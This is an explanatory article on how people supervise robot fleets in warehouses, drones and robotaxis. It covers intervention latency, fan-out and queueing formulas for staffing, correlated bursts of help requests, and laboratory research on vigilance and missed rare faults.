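# Human supervision of robot fleets: attention, intervention time and the limits of monitoring

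## What it means to supervise a fleet of robots

Supervising a robot fleet means watching a group of robots that run mostly on their own and stepping in when one goes wrong. Companies run such fleets in warehouses and hospitals, on pavements and on public roads. A few people usually look after many machines, and the economics depend on that ratio. Nickerson and Skiena (2005) pointed out in *Attention and Communication* that a remotely controllable vehicle that needs one operator full-time has little or no financial advantage over a vehicle with a driver in it. The ratio also makes supervision difficult, because each person has to divide their attention among many robots that rarely need it.

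### A shift in the warehouse

More than 3,000 robots carry packages around Amazon's four-storey warehouse in Kent, near Seattle, steering by codes on the floor. Manny Thompson, an "amnesty technician" there, keeps the floor clear so that the robots never have to stop, according to Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter*. Others work at screens. Operations managers "constantly monitor dozens of dashboards" while they deal with breakdowns and move staff around, Amazon wrote in 2025, when it introduced an AI system that recommends actions to them. A typical dashboard for mobile robots, judging by the vendor Item's product page *AMR Monitoring*, shows each robot's status, departures from its planned path, battery data and maintenance alerts. Some supervisors watch video instead, often with several robots' camera feeds side by side on one screen.

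Many problems are mundane, such as an item falling out of a storage pod (the shelving unit that a robot carries) and lying in the robots' way. Gregory Moss, a technician at a Californian warehouse, told Amazon that he switches on a signal in his vest and walks out to fetch the item, and that the robots slow down or route around him and stop if they come too close. Between 25 and 30 people on his shift wear such a vest. Workers make a similar trip to clear a blocked aisle. *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (O'Brien, 2019) describes Amanda Taillon, an Amazon worker in Connecticut who went into the fenced robot area to clear traffic jams and found it "a little nerve-racking at first" to hear machines that she couldn't see.

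A robotic arm that fails to pick up a parcel may not need a visit. Ames, in *Human workers take on new roles in a world of warehouse robots*, described the "crew chiefs" of Plus One Robotics, who sat in San Antonio watching video from warehouses in distant cities and corrected robots with a mouse click. If a vacuum cup had blown out or a box had burst open, the crew chief had to alert somebody on site. Remote workers also can't correct a robot that has lost its connection, because no click will reach it. Crown Staffing's *Robot Exception* (2025), a job advertisement for a warehouse in Kentucky, lists disconnects alongside derailments, crashes, breakdowns and fallen products as problems for a worker who goes into the robot grid in person. The same worker has to log the work by phone and make sure the system's records match the state of the equipment. People watching the dashboard depend on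 those records, because they have no reason to send help to a dead robot that the software lists as running.

People who oversee robots have many job titles, including amnesty technician, crew chief, robot exception worker and robot wrangler. In *Designing for Robot Wranglers*, Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 research papers that use the term "robot wrangler" and found that it doesn't refer to a single activity or type of person. Only some wranglers had training, and most, but not all, of the descriptions involved physical contact with the robot. Here, *supervisor* means anyone responsible for overseeing one or more robots, whatever their job title.

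### Forms of supervision

*Human in the loop* means that the system needs a person's input before it acts. For example, an arm might halt over a jumbled pile until a crew chief points out the next parcel. *Human on the loop* means that the system acts on its own while a person oversees it and can intervene, as when a manager can halt the floor robots but normally leaves them alone. There may also be no human at all. Ames mentioned that some forecasts describe a "dark warehouse" that needs only a reliable power supply.

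The same robot can pass through all of these in an hour. A delivery vehicle may drive with a person on the loop, stop at an obstacle and wait for that person's decision, then enter a tunnel where the radio link fails and nobody can intervene. The industry uses these terms more loosely. Ames put nearly everyone under "human in the loop", including the worker who roams the floor looking for jams and who is on the loop in the stricter sense.

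The term "on the loop" does not specify how the person finds out that something is wrong. In *continuous monitoring*, the supervisor must notice from displays or video, without an alert, that a robot needs help. In *request-driven supervision*, the robot detects its own difficulty and calls a person. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Attune*, where they call responding to alerts "manage-by-exception". Continuous monitoring does not require full attention at all times. Nickerson and Skiena distinguished an operator who checks each robot briefly at intervals from one who keeps a little attention on an overview map the whole time. Either way, a fault that the person overlooks goes uncorrected. Under request-driven supervision, the dangerous case is a fault that the robot's own software fails to detect, because the robot then sends no request and even an alert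 supervisor does not know to intervene.

What the supervisor can do from a distance varies too. *Remote assistance* is advice or information given to a robot that keeps control of its own movement. The crew chief's mouse click belongs here, and so, by the company's own account in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), does the work of the people who answer requests from its robotaxis. *Remote driving* is direct control of the robot's movement from a distance. Phantom Auto, another company that Ames visited in print, had staff in office cubicles who drove forklifts by live video. A slow connection hurts the two jobs very differently. Advice that arrives a second late costs a second, more or less, while a forklift driver who sees the aisle as it was a second ago may already have hit something. (Engineers also call remote driving *teleoperation*, but not consistently. Nickerson and Skiena wrote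 of an operator "teleoperating" three vehicles that drove themselves for most of the route.)

These distinctions matter because evidence about one arrangement may be nearly useless for another. Nickerson and Skiena give the example of one operator supervising three vehicles on a route with several traffic circles. The vehicles cannot handle the circles alone, and the operator can drive only one vehicle at a time. If the vehicles must keep moving, the operator has to space them so that no two are ever in a circle together. If surrounding traffic can shrink the gaps between them, the safe plan is to send them through the city one by one, and the operator might as well have a single vehicle. If each vehicle can pull over and wait its turn, spacing hardly matters. The *fan-out* (the number of robots that one person can supervise at once) therefore differs across the three cases, even though the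 person, the machines and the route are the same.

Pulling over is one way to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the safe state, usually a stop, that a robot enters when it cannot continue and has no help. Most warehouse robots can stop where they are with little consequence beyond a delay. So if supervisors take a minute to respond, that might be only a nuisance in a warehouse but make the system unacceptable on a motorway. An experiment on how well people spot rare faults on a screen applies directly to continuous monitoring, but it applies to request-driven supervision only for faults that the robots fail to report. Similarly, a company that assigns one person to answer calls from forty robots has not shown that one person can continuously monitor that many.

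### From fault to correction

*Intervention latency* is the whole time from the start of a fault to the robot's corrected behaviour. For a single intervention that works at the first attempt, it is a sum:

$$L = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

The clock starts when the fault begins, which may be well before anything shows on a screen.

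| Step | What happens | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The supervisor sees the fault, or the robot signals it | Human under continuous monitoring; technical under request-driven supervision |
| Wait | The request or alert sits until somebody is free | Organisational: staffing, shifts, priorities |
| Understand | The supervisor works out what has happened | Human, with help or hindrance from the display |
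| Decide | The supervisor chooses a response and sends a command | Human; organisational where rules require a second person's approval |
| Act | The command reaches the robot and the robot carries it out | Technical; organisational if someone has to walk there |

*Network latency*, the time that a signal takes to travel between robot and supervisor, is only a small part of this, though it is easy to measure. Suppose that a request waits forty seconds for a free supervisor, who then needs twenty more to understand the scene. Cutting the network delay from a quarter of a second to a tenth would make no difference that anyone could notice. Hiring another supervisor might. (For remote driving the sum is a poor guide, because there the network delay recurs with every movement of the controls.)

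The steps are less tidy in practice than in the table. An operator may decide to wait before intervening. One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) waited 10 to 20 seconds while a robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. This would be measured as a slow response, but it may have been good judgement. Understanding a problem can also require physical work. O'Brien described an Amazon robot that stacked crates until they toppled. The employee who dealt with it had to disable the machine, find the weak spot in the pallet and rearrange the stack before restarting the robot.

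The last step can take much longer than the others when the link is down. Nickerson and Skiena proposed measuring this delay as *communication distance*, the time until contact is possible. It is almost zero over a working radio link. For a vehicle in a tunnel, it is the time until the vehicle comes out, and if someone has to go to the robot, it is the travel time. Travel time matters in ordinary cases too. *Companies Brought in Robots. Now They Need Human ‘Robot Wranglers’* (Young, 2024) describes how Caroline Rutenberg, an Amazon technician, got an alert, crossed the warehouse floor to a robot that had stopped after a paint spill, and fixed the problem with a cloth.

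Readers therefore need to know when the clock started and stopped to interpret any published response time. The figure leaves out the first two steps if timing began when a supervisor opened the request, and the last step if it ended when the supervisor sent a command.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The steps left to humans get harder as the robots get better. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made essentially this argument about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove the operator, she wrote, but they leave behind the tasks they don't know how to automate. The remaining tasks are checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't.

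Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people don't use it often. Yet operators are likely to take over when conditions are abnormal, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack it.

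Checking that an automatic system is working properly is no easier, because people cannot keep up effective attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. As the watch goes on, they detect less or respond more slowly (the *vigilance decrement*). Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. Operators also don't check closely when the system has worked well for a long time, a habit that later researchers call *complacency*. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. There is also a logical difficulty in asking a person to judge whether the system is doing the job properly when the company installed it because it does the job better than a person.

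Bainbridge added that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A warehouse fleet could similarly hide a growing obstruction by routing around it, so the manager would see only slightly slower traffic until an aisle jammed. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

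Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by examples from other people's studies, and its operator looks after one plant, not thousands of machines. That difference weakens the paradox for robot fleets. The *event rate*, or how often something happens that the supervisor must notice or act on, is what matters, and it can be high in a large fleet even if every robot is reliable. If each of 3,000 robots needs help once a month, the staff get about a hundred calls a day and plenty of practice. Bainbridge acknowledged that frequent alarms keep an operator experienced.

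The problem shifts to unusual faults. A fault that affects each robot once in 300 years will occur about ten times a year in that building, but a technician who shares the work evenly with 29 others will see it about once in three years. Bainbridge's argument seems strongest for these faults and for continuous monitoring of small, dependable fleets. It is weaker where the robots can simply stop, and she herself advised automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and cheap.

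### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

At the moment of takeover, the supervisor lacks what researchers call *situation awareness*, a term from aviation. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* repeats, is the perception of the elements in one's surroundings, the comprehension of their meaning and the projection of their likely future. A warehouse supervisor perceives that a robot has stopped in an aisle, comprehends that a box is under its wheels and that the battery is fine, and projects that the robots behind it will soon fill the aisle.

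*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a person who has lost one or more of these levels as *out of the loop*. Such an operator may be slow to detect a failure, decide whether to intervene and find the right action, or may not manage it at all. The paper gives the example of an Eastern Airlines crew who were so preoccupied with a red cockpit light that they missed the autopilot disengaging and the aircraft starting to descend. Although "out of the loop" sounds confusingly like the earlier phrases, it describes a state of mind, so a person whose job is "on the loop" can easily be out of the loop as well.

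Slides from SA Technologies split the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that the system has failed and then understanding its state, which correspond to the noticing and understanding steps of intervention latency. In request-driven supervision, the robot's call takes care of detection, provided that its software recognises the fault, but the supervisor who answers still has to build up a picture of a place that he or she may not have looked at all day. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Nickerson and Skiena's operator can start paying attention shortly before the vehicle reaches the traffic circle because the circle is on the map, but a supervisor gets no such warning of a dropped parcel.

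### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on how well people supervise robot fleets. Mathematical models calculate the consequences of assumed fault rates and handling times, and are only as good as those assumptions. In laboratory and simulator experiments, researchers control what goes wrong and when, but the participants are usually volunteers whose mistakes harm nobody. Field trials use real robots in the places where they would work, but seldom last long enough for rare faults to occur. Records of working fleets cover far more hours, though the operating companies decide what to log and publish. Incident investigations can reconstruct a single failure almost second by second, but they do not show how often supervisors in the same position caught the fault in time.

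## Calculating how many robots one person can supervise

The simplest estimate of fan-out uses two numbers. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to get one robot working properly again. Suppose each robot in a warehouse runs for an average of 100 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute. After helping one robot, the supervisor has about 100 minutes before it needs attention again, which is long enough to help 100 others. In theory, one person can therefore supervise 101 robots.

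### The basic formula

With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, fan-out is

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the formula with a drawing in which three interactions fit into one neglect time, so one person can manage four robots. The ratio of neglect time to interaction time gives the number of other robots, and the "plus one" is the robot the supervisor has just left. The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent of one another. It also treats the average times as fixed, as if the robots took turns needing help.

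Crandall and colleagues define neglect time as the expected time before a robot's performance drops below a chosen threshold, so it depends on the threshold as well as the machine. A company that tolerates slower robots gets a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out from the same fleet. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. This test is strict, because a single robot that needs help every 20 minutes would limit the whole team to about 21 robots, even if the others rarely needed help.

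Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same formula by asking what fraction of a person's time one robot takes up. In the warehouse example that fraction is 1/101, or just under one per cent, and fan-out is its reciprocal. They also note that a designer can raise neglect time simply by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to need help. If the warehouse robots moved at half speed and needed help every 200 minutes, fan-out would rise to 201, but 201 slow robots would move about as many goods as 100 fast ones.

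### Measuring it

Neglect time was hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood put simulated robots at random places in a maze, gave them random goals and timed how long each ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Video showed that people redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end. People also gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with long ones.

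Olsen and Wood therefore switched to *activity time*, the time from a person's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is

$$FO = \frac{AT}{IT}, \qquad AT = O \times IT + NT$$

where O is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot keeps working. A car is moving almost the whole time that someone steers it, so O is close to 1, and the formula then gives the same answer as before. A warehouse robot that stands still while the supervisor sorts out its problem has an O of zero, and fan-out in the example is 100 instead of 101. The "plus one" is only there if the robot works while it is getting help.

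To measure fan-out, the researchers gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active at regular intervals. They could not time the interaction because most of it happens in the person's head, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out. If the formula is right, interaction time should depend on the interface and not on the robots' intelligence. In races between eight participants, average fan-out was 1.46 for robots that stopped at any obstacle and 5.11 for robots that could plan a way around. The calculated interaction time was nearly the same for both (3.06 and 2.88 respectively).

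This indirect test gives the formula decent support, but other races fitted it less well. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of one type of robot, the interaction figure rose from about 2.5 at a fan-out of 1.6 to 3.5 at a fan-out of 4.4. Their explanation is that interaction includes choosing which robot to help and remembering what it was doing, as well as solving the problem and giving the command. The first two probably take longer when there are more robots. If so, one minute per case may be right for a supervisor with ten robots but too short for one with a hundred.

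### What the supervisor believes

The participants who rescued robots early were acting on a guess about how long the robots would keep working without help. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds this guess into the model by splitting neglect time into the time a robot can operate by itself and the time a person estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and people fall further below that bound as their estimates become less accurate. In a study that compared the new model with the two most common older ones, both older models overestimated fan-out and the new one was more accurate.

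The warehouse example shows that it is harmful to either underestimate or overestimate how long robots can work unattended. The figures here come from the basic formula, not their model. A supervisor who thinks the robots last only 20 minutes, and checks each one for a minute at that interval, can cover 21 of them. One who thinks they last 200 minutes could visit 201 robots in turn, but each would stand idle for the second half of the interval, so only about 100 would be working at any moment. The formula doesn't reveal this shortfall because it takes the supervisor's estimate as correct.

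*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a different test domain. It also found that the new model stays bounded after calibration for measurement error, while the older ones do not. These results matter most for continuous monitoring, where the supervisor has to decide when to check each robot. Under request-driven supervision, the supervisor doesn't have to make that decision if the robots reliably call for help.

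### Adding the time robots spend waiting

Two robots may need help at the same moment, and then one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this to the formula for people who supervise drones:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1, \qquad WT = \sum WT_{queue} + \sum WT_{unnoticed}$$

A robot may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another machine, or because the supervisor has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that the robot needs help. If the warehouse robots wait one minute on average before their minute of help, fan-out falls from 101 to 51.

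Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. They counted a wait as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the person was doing nothing. These waits averaged 264 seconds, against 35 seconds for waits in the queue. Adding waits to the formula cut predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version of the software. The 36 per cent cut was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the two kinds of waiting is large.

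Cummings and Mitchell's formula seems to overcount the time robots spend waiting in a queue. While one robot waits, the supervisor is working on another, and the formula has already counted that time as the second robot's interaction time. Time is lost when the supervisor doesn't notice that a robot is waiting, because the supervisor could have been helping it. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a cautious upper limit, not a prediction. Waits also depend on the size of the fleet, so a manager can't use waits measured with four drones to predict what would happen with forty.

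### Requests as a queue

Queueing theory can calculate how waits grow with the fleet. The simplest model, the M/M/1 queue, has one supervisor, requests that arrive independently at random, and cases whose lengths vary randomly around an average. If λ requests arrive per minute and the supervisor can handle μ per minute, the mean wait before help begins is

$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}$$

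Fifty warehouse robots make about one request every two minutes, so λ is 0.5. With μ at 1, the mean wait is one minute. Eighty robots make 0.8 requests a minute, and the mean wait is four minutes. The wait quadruples while the supervisor's *utilisation*, the share of working time spent handling robots, rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

As utilisation approaches 100 per cent, the formula gives waits that grow without limit. This overstates the problem, because a robot that is already waiting makes no new requests. A model that allows for this gives shorter waits, especially for large fleets:

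| Robots per supervisor | Mean wait, simple formula | Mean wait if waiting robots make no new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 minute | 0.9 minutes |
| 80 | 4 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 95 | 19 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 101 | No limit | 7.6 minutes |

A supervisor with 101 robots, the number fan-out allows, would keep about 93 of them working, and a robot in trouble would wait nearly eight minutes for one minute of help.

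Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens when a robot waits. Researchers usually describe fan-out as an upper bound on team size, but Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concluded that it is a lower bound on the maximum team size when task lengths vary or the robots differ. Both views make sense in the example. With 101 robots, the supervisor is still free 7 per cent of the time because sometimes no robot needs help, so a 102nd robot would add a little output. A company can go past 101 if waiting only reduces output, but it has to stay far below that number if a stopped robot blocks a main aisle or a traffic lane. Mau also found in simulations that robots lose less time if the supervisor gives priority to tasks that get them running again sooner.

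A common compromise is to leave supervisors some idle time. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to repair robots in space, recommends planning for a utilisation of no more than 60 to 70 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70 per cent. The two limits agree partly by luck, because the first is based on queues and the second on human performance. In the warehouse, 70 per cent would mean about 70 robots per supervisor and a wait of a little over two minutes.

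An average also doesn't show how much cases vary in length. Suppose that 49 cases out of 50 take about 25 seconds and the fiftieth, perhaps a toppled pallet, takes half an hour. The average is still one minute. But for 50 robots, the standard formula for a queue with cases of varying length gives a mean wait of about nine minutes instead of one minute, because every robot that calls during the long case must wait for it to end.

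### Sharing robots between supervisors

Most of these waits shrink if several supervisors share one fleet. Two hundred of the warehouse robots together make two requests a minute. With three supervisors, the mean wait is two minutes if each is assigned a third of the fleet, but about 27 seconds if any of them can take any request. The workload is the same, but no robot has to wait for a busy supervisor while another is free.

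This figure comes from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing. With c supervisors and a workload a = λ/μ (here 2, the number of supervisors who are busy on average), the probability that a request has to wait is

$$P_W = \left[\,1 + \left(1 - \frac{a}{c}\right)\frac{c!}{a^c}\sum_{j=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^j}{j!}\,\right]^{-1}$$

and the mean wait is P_W / (cμ − λ). With three supervisors, 44 per cent of requests wait. With four, 17 per cent do and the mean wait drops to 5 seconds. A fifth supervisor could save at most those 5 seconds.

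Some robots can't wait for a supervisor. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, studied self-driving cars merging onto motorways, where a car that gets no supervisor merges without one. They used a related formula, Erlang B, which gives the fraction of requests that arrive when every supervisor is busy. In the warehouse example, that fraction is 21 per cent with three supervisors. Getting it below one in a thousand takes eight supervisors, each of whom would be busy for only a quarter of the time.

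Hickert and colleagues simulated a day of traffic at 1,097 merge points in three neighbouring Californian counties, chosen partly because their driving laws and conditions are similar. A single team covering all three counties needed fewer supervisors than three separate county teams combined, and the saving grew as the required reliability rose. Pooling assumes that any supervisor can handle any robot. This is plausible for people working at screens, but much less so for technicians who have to walk to the machine.

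### When many robots ask at once

All of these formulas treat requests as independent, but one fault can make many robots ask for help at once. If the wireless network fails in half of the warehouse and 100 of the 200 robots ask for help when it returns, three supervisors need about 33 minutes to handle those requests alone. The other robots keep having ordinary problems in the meantime, so clearing the queue takes a little over an hour. Answering all 100 requests within five minutes would take about 20 supervisors, who would be busy for a tenth of their time on a normal day.

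A failure that makes half the fleet request help in the same minute barely changes the average request rate. Two requests a minute is about 86,000 a month, and one such failure a month adds 100, or roughly 0.1 per cent. A manager who puts the new average into Erlang C will still get three or four supervisors. The formula assumes that robots need help independently of one another, in which case half the fleet would almost never call in the same minute. But robots in one building share a network, a power supply and a software version, so they can fail together. Robotaxis also share streets, and when a blackout in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, many of Waymo's cars requested help at around the same time.

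Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out staffing for requests that arrive in batches. They had a different cause in mind, a support centre that turns one car's request into many simulated situations and sends them to many people at once, but the mathematics carries over. For batches of n requests that arrive λ times a minute, with enough staff that nobody waits, the number of cases in progress has

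$$\text{mean} = \frac{n\lambda}{\mu}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{n(n+1)\lambda}{2\mu}$$

If the warehouse still averages two requests a minute, the mean stays at 2 whatever the batch size, n. The variance is n + 1, so the standard deviation rises from about 1.4 for single requests to about 10 for batches of a hundred, and staffing has to cover those swings. Daw and colleagues found that doubling the batch size doubles the staff needed, but doubling how often batches arrive requires less than double. For example, Los Angeles has just over twice the driving of Minneapolis and would need about 1.8 times the staff. Daw and colleagues also showed that a planner who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people.

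A fleet can need far more operators in an emergency than it does on average. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) estimates that if every vehicle in the United States drove itself, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could handle one five-minute request per 397 hours of driving. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) compares this with an emergency in which a whole city needs remote drivers at once. Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at a typical moment, nearly eight times the estimated number of operators for the entire country.

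Demand for supervisors has peaks even on ordinary days. In Hickert and colleagues' simulation of Los Angeles County, with self-driving cars making up a quarter of traffic, merges needed about 8 supervisors on average and 32 at the busiest moment. A ratio of staff to vehicles, such as the one Waymo has disclosed, is therefore of little use by itself for estimating how long a robot would wait for help on a bad day.

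One response is to plan for the largest burst rather than the average. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) does this for pools of spare drones, where the usual formulas also assume random demand. Another is to make waiting harmless, which is easier for a warehouse robot than for a car. A third is to apply one command to many robots, since a hundred robots that stopped for the same reason may all need the same command. In three experiments, Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that people need such group control to supervise robots at large scale, but that it leaves them less able to observe and direct individual robots.

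### Switching, fatigue and missed faults

The models assume that interaction time is constant and has been measured correctly. Interaction time includes switching time, which the supervisor needs to recall or work out what the next robot was doing. Crandall and colleagues include a switching interval in their diagrams, during which the robot's performance may keep falling. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements when a person turned to another drone, but not when that person had understood its situation, so they couldn't measure switching time separately. Experimenters have since measured it more directly. Even a short switching time can make robots wait much longer. If switching adds 30 seconds to each one-minute case, the mean wait for 50 robots rises from 1 minute to 4.5 in the simple formula, and to about 3 if waiting robots make no new requests.

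Fatigue has the same effect. A supervisor who slows down in the seventh hour of a shift takes longer over each interaction than in the first, and the queue grows faster than the interaction time does. None of these formulas includes the hour of the day, and Hickert and colleagues also left out breaks and the pauses people need between tasks, so their staffing figures are minimums.

Missed faults are probably the most serious omission. Cummings and Mitchell's formula can include the delay from missed faults, but only after someone has measured it, and the queueing formulas assume that every fault produces a request. With four supervisors and 200 robots, the mean wait in the queue is 5 seconds. If one fault in a hundred produces no request and goes unnoticed for an hour, the average delay rises by 36 seconds, about seven times the wait in the queue. Hiring a fifth person to answer requests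 would not reduce this added delay.

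## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

Since the 1940s, psychologists have asked people to watch a display for rare faults and measured how often they miss them. Few of these experiments involve robots, but the task resembles monitoring a robot fleet continuously.

### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he studied the operators' working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory. A pointer like a clock hand moved around a plain white background, one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps. The volunteer watched for two hours and had to respond to every double jump. About one movement in 150 was a signal,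 and a volunteer who looked away during a signal missed it.

Volunteers missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in the second. After that, they got only slightly worse. The experiment was the first laboratory demonstration of the vigilance decrement.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) also summarises the remedies Mackworth tested. A telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline, and so could telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive made no difference. In a later experiment by other researchers, interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced missed signals and the slowing of responses.

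In most later studies, the decline in performance comes early. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, place most of it in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. This curve is an average over many people. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow it closely, and that some studies find no decline at all.

Lack of sleep and hard-to-see signals make the decrement worse. For robot fleets, the most important factor is probably a low event rate. (Here "event rate" means how often the events people are watching for occur, though psychologists often use it for everything that appears on the display, including the clock hand's normal steps.) In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds. In some rows, one disc was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows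 with a larger disc varied from 2 to 36 per cent, and people detected a smaller proportion of these discs when they were rarer. People also became less willing to report a larger disc as the session went on, especially when there were few to find.

How long the signal lasts also matters. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time for signals that stay in view. A supervisor who overlooks a stalled robot at first may notice it a minute later, because it is still stalled. A robot that passes too close to a worker gives only a brief signal, more like the double jump.

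### Not seeing a fault and not reporting it

A supervisor who fails to report a fault may not have seen it, or may have seen something odd and decided it wasn't worth reporting. *Signal detection theory* separates these failures. Suppose a supervisor watches short video clips of robots and forms an impression of how wrong each clip looks. Clips with a fault look worse on average, but some normal clips look odd too, so the two groups overlap. The supervisor therefore needs a cut-off, and reports every clip that looks worse than it.

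*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average faulty clip and the average normal clip, measured in standard deviations. The *response criterion* is the position of the cut-off. If H is the share of faulty clips that the supervisor reports and F is the share of normal clips that he or she reports by mistake, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{cut-off} = -z(F)$$

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. (Researchers usually measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages. Measuring it from the average normal clip makes the example simpler.)

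| Supervisor | Faults reported | Normal clips reported | d′ | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the shift | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| More reluctant to report | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Less able to see the difference | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Not looking at 18% of clips | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 1.1 |

In the last three rows, the supervisor reports the same share of faults and only the false reports differ, but the remedies are different. A manager could encourage a reluctant supervisor by making it clear that false reports are welcome. That won't help someone who can't make out the fault on a blurred video feed and needs a clearer picture, and neither measure will help someone who is looking elsewhere. Klein and Feltmate point out that not looking is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two problems, and the figures in the last row resemble such a mixture.

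Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these failures causes the vigilance decrement. In that year Broadbent and Gregory published experiments in which people's cut-off became stricter during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Raja Parasuraman later tried to reconcile such results, and concluded that sensitivity falls only when things appear in quick succession and the person has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In one of his experiments, people listened to a series of tones and reported any that were slightly louder. Their sensitivity fell when there were 30 tones a minute but not when there were 15. It didn't fall at either rate when they had to pick out a tone from a burst of noise, which doesn't require remembering a standard.

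If this is right, a display could help supervisors by showing a robot's normal speed next to its current speed, so they don't have to compare it with a remembered standard.

The evidence for a loss of sensitivity is still disputed. See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues objected that participants in modern experiments make so few false reports that the number can hardly fall further. A person who is only becoming more reluctant to report events therefore appears to be losing sensitivity.

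They tested this by asking people to watch a series of words and report any four-legged animal. For one group, they added a few animals without four legs, which attracted more false reports. When they compared only responses to these animals and to the real targets, the cut-off for reporting shifted but sensitivity did not fall. In a more recent analysis of a large data set, the apparent loss of sensitivity also disappeared, and lapses of attention explained the missed targets. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every situation. Of the three causes, growing reluctance to report is the best supported, and lapses seem more likely than they once did.

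The reluctance to report signals may be a reasonable adjustment. According to one theory, people start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies supports this. If the theory also holds for robot fleets, a supervisor who has trained on simulations full of faults will become less willing to report a fault during the first quiet weeks of the job.

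### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if the picture stays in view until they answer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking people to search images for a target. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It differs from the vigilance decrement, in which people miss more targets as a watch goes on.

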